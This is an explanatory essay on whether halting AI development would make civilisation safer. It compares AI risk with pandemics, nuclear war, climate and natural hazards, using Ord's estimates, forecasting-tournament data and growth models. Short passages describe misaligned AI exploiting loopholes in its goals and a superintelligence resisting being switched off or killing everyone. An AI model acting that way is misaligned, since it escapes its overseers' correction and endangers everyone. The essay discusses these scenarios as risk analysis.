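# Would halting AI make civilisation safer? The case against a halt, and the replies

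## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People disagree about whether halting the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) would make civilisation safer. Opponents of a halt argue that it would leave people exposed to pandemics, wars and other disasters that better AI could help prevent. Supporters reply that AI is itself the largest danger, and that no help against the others is worth the risk of building it. In 2023 an open letter proposed a six-month stop. Later proposals range from slower development to a worldwide ban.

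### Two risky futures

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes dangers both in building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and in never building it. If nobody builds it, about 170,000 people go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity still faces a background danger that he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Building it could produce an AI that is catastrophically hostile to human interests, but could also remove many of the older threats. He compares the choice to deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal condition.

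Economists have made a similar point about technology in general. A stagnant world is still at risk if dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that earlier work on the subject treated a stagnant world as perfectly safe.

Existing models would also stay in use during a halt, and people could still do harm with them. Bostrom considers the possibility that systems just short of human level spread the ability to make bioweapons or help to trigger a major war. A halt at that point could leave the world in an unusually dangerous position.

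All this shows only that the two futures need comparing, which doesn't mean they are equally dangerous. Enthusiasts for AI need to make the comparison too. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, discusses the promise of medical breakthroughs in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that doubling life expectancy isn't worth a risk of everybody dying or losing their freedom.

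The answer also depends on whose safety counts. Deaths from ageing weigh heavily in Bostrom's comparison because he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the possible lives of all future generations, so humanity's survival matters far more than a few decades' delay in medicine. A policy could therefore lengthen the expected life of people alive today and still make civilisation less likely to last.

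### Catastrophes, hazards and transitions

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A civilisational catastrophe is a disaster that breaks down organised society over much of the world, whether or not recovery is possible. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk in much the same way. Philosophers have not settled the details. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value.

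The distinction matters because the two sides often have different disasters in mind. A supervolcano or a nuclear war might wreck civilisation but leave survivors, whereas the worst AI scenarios leave none. Comparing the probability of nuclear war with the probability of extinction by AI therefore leaves out the difference in severity.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For an old boiler, it could be the chance of failing this winter, given that it has lasted this long. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk. In the notation of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft, if that total is $X$, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is $e^{-X}$.

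Suppose, as an invented example, that the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity then has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the yearly rates never add up to more than 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. So a small yearly danger is eventually fatal unless it keeps shrinking, and much of the argument about AI is about whether AI would make it shrink.

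State risk is danger that builds up with every year spent in a given condition. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes from making a change, however long the change takes. A family in a house with bad wiring runs a state risk, since ten years there are more dangerous than one. Rewiring the house carries a step risk, because the electrician might start a fire whether the job lasts two days or four. According to the EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction. The entry gives asteroids as an example of a state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

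A delay always adds state risk, and it lowers the step risk of AI only if people use the time well, for example by learning how to make AI systems reliable. Pace can also matter, because dangerous experiments may be worse when run in parallel than in sequence, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their conference slides (2025). They also acknowledge in their 2024 draft that a permanent stop has one advantage over a postponement, since it avoids the most advanced experiments altogether.

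### Misalignment and the order of inventions

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Similarly, a manager who pays call-centre staff by the number of calls they finish may find them hanging up on difficult customers, which meets the target but defeats its purpose. Bengio compares misalignment to lawyers maximising a client's profit while respecting the letter of the law. He adds that such loopholes are hard to spot in advance because engineers design how an AI system learns and do not directly design its behaviour.

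The same fault would be far harder to correct in a superintelligence. Chess programs already beat every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in science, strategy and persuasion, and people might not be able to switch it off once they noticed something was wrong.

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, rather than choosing a single speed for all technology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives seat belts as an example of a protective technology, and points to the engineers who are building new encryption now, before quantum computers can break the old kind. He also suggests that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, the people of the Americas might have escaped the pandemics that European ships brought. In AI, the equivalent is to advance safety methods faster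 than capability.

### What "halting AI" can mean

The phrase covers at least four policies, and an argument that works against one may fail against another.

A fixed pause ends on a set date. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month halt to work on systems more advanced than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. An open-ended ban has no set end date. Bostrom cites the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. He notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

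A limit on frontier AI would stop the most capable general models but not weaker or more specialised systems. Pacing slows the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

The case against halting is strongest against the open-ended ban, because state risk accumulates for as long as the ban lasts. It is much weaker against a six-month pause. At the invented hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, six months of waiting adds a risk of about one in two thousand, which a modest improvement in AI safety would outweigh. Critics of a short pause need another argument, such as that it would not work as intended.

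The case that AI could protect civilisation from other dangers counts against a frontier limit only if the important protection will come from the most capable general systems. The essay *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, written in reply to the 2023 letter, lists ways AI could reduce other dangers. Several of its examples are specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the machine learning that NASA uses to find dangerous asteroids. A frontier limit could leave those tools running.

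The objection mostly doesn't apply to pacing, unless merely slowing progress also does more harm than good. Bostrom himself finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan includes a short pause after the technology is ready and before its full release.

### The claims on each side

The case against a halt rests on four claims: dangers other than AI are large; AI can reduce them; a halt would have serious downsides or would backfire; and enforcing one would concentrate power. Only some of these claims depend on each other. Other dangers are a reason to build AI only if AI can reduce them. But someone could think AI is the worst danger of all and still fear that a badly enforced halt would make matters worse.

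Sandberg argues that the other dangers are likely to grow, because continued research will eventually produce deadly technologies that are cheap, small and hard to monitor, whatever the law says. Bans have a poor record against such technologies. The opposing claim is that the danger from AI outweighs the others. Bostrom once leaned this way. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 27* reports that in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he judged the state risk of waiting in a world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI. Bengio worries about AI because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend.

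Optimists expect AI to reduce the other dangers through earlier detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, better diplomacy and better science generally. Much of this is still only a possibility, and the essay written against the pause letter calls some of its own remedies for supervolcanoes speculative. Sandberg reports a stronger version, in which a safe superintelligence could detect and solve nearly any global problem, though he thinks some risks might defeat even that. Both versions depend heavily on the AI being safe.

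Bengio doubts that well-meaning people with good AI systems would reliably defeat the bad ones. An attacker can prepare a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. Human attackers hesitate because the disease may kill them too, but a hostile AI would not have that reason to hold back.

A halt would delay all of AI's benefits, including protective ones. Opponents also fear that a less careful country would take the lead, or that unused improvements in chips and methods would build up during a pause (an overhang) and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Bengio replies that a late cure for cancer is still a cure. He adds that winning a race wouldn't help if the winner lost control, because the harm from a rogue AI wouldn't stop at national borders. He thinks a treaty is worth attempting if governments see a common interest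 in it and can check each other's compliance.

Checking compliance raises a worry about power, because a ban on computing infrastructure and research needs inspectors with wide authority, and somebody has to control the inspectors. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one body decides. Frontier AI currently needs such facilities, but a great many people want it and no single body decides. Supporters of restraint reply that unrestrained development concentrates power too. Bengio points out that few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced systems, and that autocrats could use AI to entrench themselves. He wants public oversight of whoever builds these systems.

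### The main camps and the problem of measurement

Growth economists such as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technical progress often lowers cumulative risk, partly because richer societies will pay more for safety. In *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress, 2020), Aschenbrenner wrote that stagnation is the risky choice. Other economists disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI does nothing to reduce existential risk, and finds that faster growth then raises the hazard rate of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that standard economic models give a reason to put more weight on safety relative to growth.

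Technology optimists such as the economist Tyler Cowen expect more intelligence and better science to reduce danger on balance. Advocates of defensive technology would focus on developing protective technologies. Sandberg thinks it is easier to win political support for funding safer inventions than for prohibition. Some leaders of frontier AI laboratories want to pace AI development.

Supporters of a ban think these positions are far too relaxed. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill everyone and the ability to do it. Häggström also objects to speed, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's 2026 paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

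Cowen conceded in a 2023 Bloomberg column, carried by the Bangkok Post, that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk, but he thought it more likely to lower it. He also complained that the pessimists were asking people to stop a major technology on the basis of very little peer-reviewed research, and noted that financial markets showed no sign that investors expected doom. His complaint about research is fair, but it also applies to his own forecast.

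Bengio agrees that nobody has a quantitative model of the future of AI, but he argues that expert surveys and arguments that can't yet be put into numbers still carry some information. When the possible loss includes everyone, he wants very strong evidence of safety before developers proceed, whereas Cowen would let them continue unless there is strong evidence of danger.

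## How much danger there is besides AI

The case for AI as a protector depends on how large the dangers besides AI are. The two most thorough attempts to quantify them, a table in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and a 2022 forecasting tournament, produced very different numbers.

### Ord's table

Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The figures are his personal judgements.

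| Danger | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
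| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The "other" line covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, according to the commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

The risks other than AI in Ord's table add up to about 9 per cent. Almost all of that comes from engineered pandemics and the two catch-all entries. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war together account for about 0.2 percentage points. An AI that eliminated all four would therefore remove very little of the existential risk in the table, though it might save billions of lives.

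Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The commentary calls even that surprisingly confident, and says it is unclear what "unaligned AI" includes. If Ord was counting only systems that escape human control, the risk from deliberate misuse of AI would be additional to his 1 in 10. His figure also allows for the work he expects people to do on AI safety, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, so the risk from a careless project would be higher.

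In *The Precipice Revisited*, four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed the four biggest topics. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw mixed news on pandemics and AI. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, for instance, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He gave no new estimates, because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much.

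### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events no more than two years away. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk in general.

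Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for distant events the organisers paid people partly for predicting the other participants' answers. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

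Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, set the superforecasters' median answers beside Ord's.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
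| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 16.7% |

The experts were more pessimistic. AI specialists put the risk from AI at 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction, and nuclear specialists put the risk from nuclear weapons at 8 per cent and 0.55 per cent. For all causes combined, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports.

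### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from definitions. Ord counts a permanent collapse or a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, while the tournament's definition covered only the death of nearly everyone. He also looks twenty years further ahead. But these differences can't explain much of the gap, because they also apply to nuclear war, where his estimate is close to the superforecasters'. For engineered pathogens, his estimate is more than 300 times theirs.

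The disagreement is mostly about things that have never happened. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where they had past data, such as on global warming, but disagreed about engineered pandemics and AI. Ord also assigns more than 5 per cent to unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers, while the superforecasters' total leaves only about half a percentage point for everything the tournament didn't ask about by name.

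The median also doesn't show how high the most worried participants' forecasts were. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds from the individual forecasts that the mean forecast of the yearly risk of extinction by AI is about nine times the median. Seven of 163 people put that risk at exactly zero. Ord's numbers look much less unusual when compared with the forecasts of the tournament's worried minority than with the median.

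The estimates also depended on who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. And people are bad at expressing tiny probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

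Four months of argument moved neither side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if both sides were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

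The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results, covering 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk, so the data don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction.

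The AI results weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low figure. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was then 1 per cent. Without that assumption, the same people had put the chance of extinction by AI at about 0.2 per cent. The higher figure is the better starting point for anyone who now thinks such AI is likely.

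### Natural dangers

Natural extinction risk is the easiest to put an upper bound on, because the argument needs only the record of how long humans have survived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years. At a steady hazard rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is $e^{-2.3}$, or about 10 per cent. A higher rate would make that chance smaller still, so a higher rate is unlikely.

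One objection is that the record has to look good, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore checked their bound against evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, including the extinction rates of other mammals. The bound is about 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's 1 in 10,000, but it covers only extinction. Stone Age people didn't depend on power grids or food imports, so their survival is little evidence of whether a modern civilisation would collapse after a huge eruption.

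AI can add little to what people have already done to protect Earth from asteroids. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one of that size hits Earth this century is about 1 in 120,000. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was ten kilometres across. The machine learning that NASA already uses could help find asteroids less than a kilometre across, which might save a city or a country. Deflecting an asteroid requires a spacecraft, and NASA showed in 2022 that it could shift a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a probe into it. AI could do harm here mainly by making deflection cheap, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

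Supervolcanoes are a larger danger and harder to do anything about. Toba erupted 74,000 years ago, and estimates of how often eruptions that large occur range from once in 60,000 years to once in six million. Volcanologists doubt that one eruption could kill everyone. Software already helps seismologists find small earthquakes in noisy recordings, and better AI might give earlier warning of an eruption, but nobody knows how to stop one. A warning would let people leave the area, but it would help much less with the years of poor harvests that follow. AI could help with those mainly by planning food supplies and finding crops that grow in the cold. A false alarm could also do harm by causing a needless evacuation and making people ignore the next warning.

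### Climate change

Ord's reasons for lowering his estimate of the climate risk had little to do with AI. Emissions are now heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk was in the extreme cases, so ruling some of them out lowers it. A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* points out that the IPCC also expects serious damage at lower temperatures than before, which partly offsets this reduction.

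Google DeepMind's AI model already matches or beats leading conventional models at predicting hurricane paths. Better warnings save lives, but they do almost nothing to reduce existential risk, because no hurricane threatens humanity as a whole.

To reduce the long-term risk, AI would have to help cut emissions or remove carbon, and progress there has been slow. The tournament's superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had predicted. AI might find better materials for both technologies, but it can't by itself build the plants or persuade anyone to pay for them. Its data centres also use a great deal of electricity, some of it from fossil fuels.

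### Nuclear war

Ord raised his assessment of the nuclear risk for several reasons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had stopped paying for it.

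Forecasters in the tournament disagreed even about what probability to start from. Some started from zero, since no nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or gave weight to the near misses of the Cold War. They disagreed most about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. One group of modellers estimates that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Another finds that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. AI could run such models faster, but nobody has measurements from a real nuclear war to check them against.

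AI might help more with verification. Software can search satellite images for new silos or count launchers far faster than people can, which would make cheating on a treaty harder. But the same software can find targets. Countries hide missiles on lorries and submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a first strike. If AI made those missiles easy to find, a country would have a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before losing them.

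Early warning has a similar problem, and also a statistical one. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An AI that compared satellite, radar and other data might catch such errors sooner. But real attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an excellent system will be false. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in ten thousand, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train an AI on, so they must rely on simulations.

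Petrov could doubt the warning system partly because he knew it was new and crude, but an officer whose system has been right for years may not. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is sensible, but a president with ten minutes to decide would still depend on what the warning system and its software show. An AI adviser could help in those minutes by pointing out other explanations for an alarm or suggesting a reply short of war, but it could also make leaders feel that they must act as fast as the machines.

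There is no good estimate of whether AI will raise or lower the nuclear risk overall, and the tournament's forecasters listed this among their open questions. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), which surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, gives some idea of how far the risk might be cut. The median expert expected one proposal to cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, and the median superforecaster expected it to do so by 15 per cent. If AI achieved a 25 per cent cut, the tournament superforecasters' 4 per cent risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would fall to 3 per cent. On Ord's figures, the same cut would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by only 1 in 4,000.

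### The break-even rule

How much risk from AI would be worth accepting in exchange for its protection? Let $R$ be the total risk from everything else over some period, $f$ the fraction of it that AI removes, and $a$ the risk that AI adds. Without AI, the chance of survival is $1-R$. With AI, people have to survive both AI itself and whatever remains of the other dangers, so, if the two are independent, the chance is $(1-a)(1-(1-f)R)$. AI lowers the total risk when the second number is larger than the first, which rearranges to

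$$a < \frac{fR}{1-(1-f)R}.$$

If AI removes every other risk, $f$ is 1 and the rule becomes $a < R$. On Ord's figures, $R$ is about 0.09 and $a$ is 0.10, so even then AI adds more risk than it removes within one century. If AI removes only half of the other risk, it breaks even at an added risk of about 4.7 per cent, less than half of Ord's estimate.

The result changes if the other dangers return every century at the same level. The chance of surviving $T$ centuries without AI is then $0.91^T$, while an AI that permanently ends all other risk leaves a 90 per cent chance however long the period. The two chances are equal after about 1.1 centuries. After ten centuries, the chance of survival is 39 per cent without AI and still 90 per cent with it. If AI removes only half of the other risk, the two chances are equal after about 2.2 centuries.

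So the same figures count against AI for someone thinking about the next eighty years and in favour of it for someone thinking about the next thousand. The long-term argument for building it depends heavily on the vaguest entries in Ord's table. If AI could protect people only from asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, the risk it removed would take about fifty centuries to equal the risk it added. The other entries are mostly technologies that don't exist yet, and AI may speed up the development of some of them.

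The comparison is also between building AI now and never building it. Someone who expects to build it eventually has to ask how much risk a year's delay adds. On Ord's figures, the other dangers add a little under a tenth of a percentage point each year, so waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by at least that much. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that it would lower that risk by a full percentage point, starting from 50 per cent in 2022. Even if that guess is several times too high, delay would still reduce the total risk. Reducing risk over a long time horizon is therefore a reason not to give up AI for ever, but it hardly justifies hurrying.

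On the tournament's figures, the answer depends on the kind of disaster. For catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would offset its own risk by 2100 if it removed a bit under 30 per cent of the risk from other causes. The experts' medians imply that even removing all of that risk wouldn't be enough. For extinction, the superforecasters leave about 0.6 per cent for causes other than AI, and AI would have to remove roughly three-fifths of that to offset its own risk. If AI's own risk were 1 per cent, about what the superforecasters expect if human-level AI arrives by 2070, it couldn't offset that even by removing all the other risk. These sums are rough, since subtracting one median from another doesn't give any real person's forecast.

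The rule also treats AI as a danger that people face once and then leave behind. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, discuss a follow-up study that casts doubt on this. The institute brought together eleven sceptics of AI risk and eleven people who were worried about it. The sceptics gave AI a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group gave it 25 per cent. But when the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included disasters in which AI halves the population and leaves the survivors much worse off, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. If the sceptics are right, AI is partly a state risk, and a longer horizon adds to its dangers as well as its benefits.

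## The Trammell-Aschenbrenner model: does faster progress lower total risk?

The best-known formal argument against stagnation rests on the fact that a small danger that never goes away is eventually fatal. Leopold Aschenbrenner posted the first draft of the argument, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, in September 2019, when he was a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would raise the danger at first but improve the chance of survival in the long run.

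Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell, and their 2024 draft sets out the mathematics. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, they argue, people don't have to choose between prosperity and safety. The model covers technology as a whole, so applying the result to AI requires a further argument.

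### Less time at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world that has no safety policy. They represent the overall level of technology by a single number, $A$, which rises without limit. The hazard rate, $\delta(A)$, depends only on $A$. It might be high when many people can engineer viruses and nobody can make vaccines quickly, and lower once vaccine development catches up.

Cumulative risk, $X$, is the hazard rate added up over all future time:

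$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt.$$

The same total can be added up by level of technology instead of by date. Let $\dot A$ be the speed of progress, meaning how much $A$ rises in a year. Crossing a small stretch of technology $dA$ then takes $dA/\dot A$ years, just as driving one mile at 30 miles an hour takes a thirtieth of an hour. Substituting this for $dt$ gives

$$X=\int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

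Speed is now in the denominator. Progress has to pass through every level at any speed, so going faster means less time and less risk at each one.

Suppose that the next stage of technological development carries a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year and that the world is safe afterwards. If that stage lasts 100 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. Shortening it to 50 years halves the cumulative hazard to 0.1 and raises the chance of survival to 90 per cent.

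In this model, acceleration can lower total risk even when it makes the next few decades more dangerous, because it makes the most dangerous period come sooner and pass more quickly. A reader discussing *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed that in one of the 2019 draft's graphs, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. Someone who cares mainly about this century could therefore accept the model and still want to slow down.

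Another forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that the argument fails if the peak of danger is high enough. In the simple model the argument still holds, because a higher peak gives people more reason to get past it quickly. The objection is stronger if people could stop before the peak and remain at that stage for a very long time, or if moving faster raised the peak.

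All of this requires the hazard rate to eventually fall towards zero fast enough for $X$ to be finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, with or without a temporary burst of progress.

### How dangerous is a halted world?

If technological progress stops permanently, the hazard rate stays where it was. At a constant hazard rate $h$, civilisation's chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, which falls to one half when $t=\ln 2/h$.

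| Yearly hazard in the halted world | Even chance of catastrophe within | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 years | 14% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 90% |

No halted world survives for ever in this model, but the difference between 347 years and 6,900 years is longer than recorded history. How much the argument matters in practice depends on which row of the table is right.

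Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1 per cent for the present hazard, which they take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate economics. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about the same. But a complete halt would remove some of the risk from engineered pandemics and future technologies, which makes up most of his non-AI total. If the halted world kept only his risks from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and nature, the chance of catastrophe would take more than 20,000 years to reach 50 per cent. If it also kept his entire risk from engineered pandemics, that would take about 1,900 years. Some of the pandemic risk would certainly remain, since people can already do dangerous things with biology, but nobody knows how much.

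The calculation also assumes that people in the halted world never get better at managing the old dangers. That seems too pessimistic, because countries can dismantle warheads or inspect each other's laboratories without inventing anything.

### Why richer societies might be safer

So far the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that on its own it would leave people accelerating in "blind hope". They therefore add an economic argument that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. The hazard rate could then rise and fall like pollution in a country that industrialises first and cleans up later. Economists call that pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, and the version for existential risk is the existential risk Kuznets curve.

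In the model, $A$ now also sets the most that people could consume, and $x$ is the fraction they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by refusing to use a dangerous technology. The hazard rate is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1,$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall scale. Because $\alpha$ is positive, better technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people do something about it, which concedes a good deal to the pessimists. Because $\beta$ is above 1, the first sacrifices for safety achieve the most.

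The condition that $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$ matters most. Consumption is $C=Ax$, so the hazard rate equals $\bar\delta A^{\alpha-\beta}C^{\beta}$. If people hold consumption constant and spend all the gains from growth on safety, the hazard rate falls as technology improves. If $\beta$ were smaller than $\alpha$, the hazard rate would rise even then, and only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe. Aschenbrenner gave a similar warning in his early paper that if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly, people may be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe.

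Survival also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with $\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Above 1, each further doubling adds less, and wellbeing has an upper limit. People in the model give up enough consumption for the hazard rate to fall fast enough for survival only if $\gamma$ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from macroeconomics.

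Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Nobody gives up consumption for safety until about 2050, and the hazard rate climbs by 2 per cent a year to a little under 0.2 per cent before it falls. The chance of surviving indefinitely, counted from the present, is about 65 per cent. They chose several of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so these figures aren't forecasts.

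The hazard rate falls much more slowly than it rises. With their inputs, it eventually drops by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. A century after the peak, people would be prosperous but very heavily regulated, consuming less than a third of what they could and giving up the rest for safety.

The economist Charles Jones had already developed the idea that growth makes people cautious in 2016. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes his result and Aschenbrenner's as a "pivot to safety", in which a richer society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival. So in these models growth leads to safety partly by making people willing to slow down.

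Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy strengthens the case for speed, because acceleration still shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and people who expect a richer future have a reason to be more careful now. Slow growth can be nearly as bad as none. With the values they assume, if technology grew only as a power of time, that power would have to exceed five for humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely.

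### When safety keeps its old pace

The model speeds up everything that affects risk by the same amount, vaccines as well as viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to show what happens otherwise. Let the hazard rate be $A_t x_t$, where $x_t=(1+t)^{-2}$ now stands for safety measures that improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology moves. If technology grows as $A_t=(1+t)^k$, then

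$$X=\int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt=\frac{1}{1-k}\quad\text{if } k<1,$$

and $X$ is infinite if $k$ is 1 or more.

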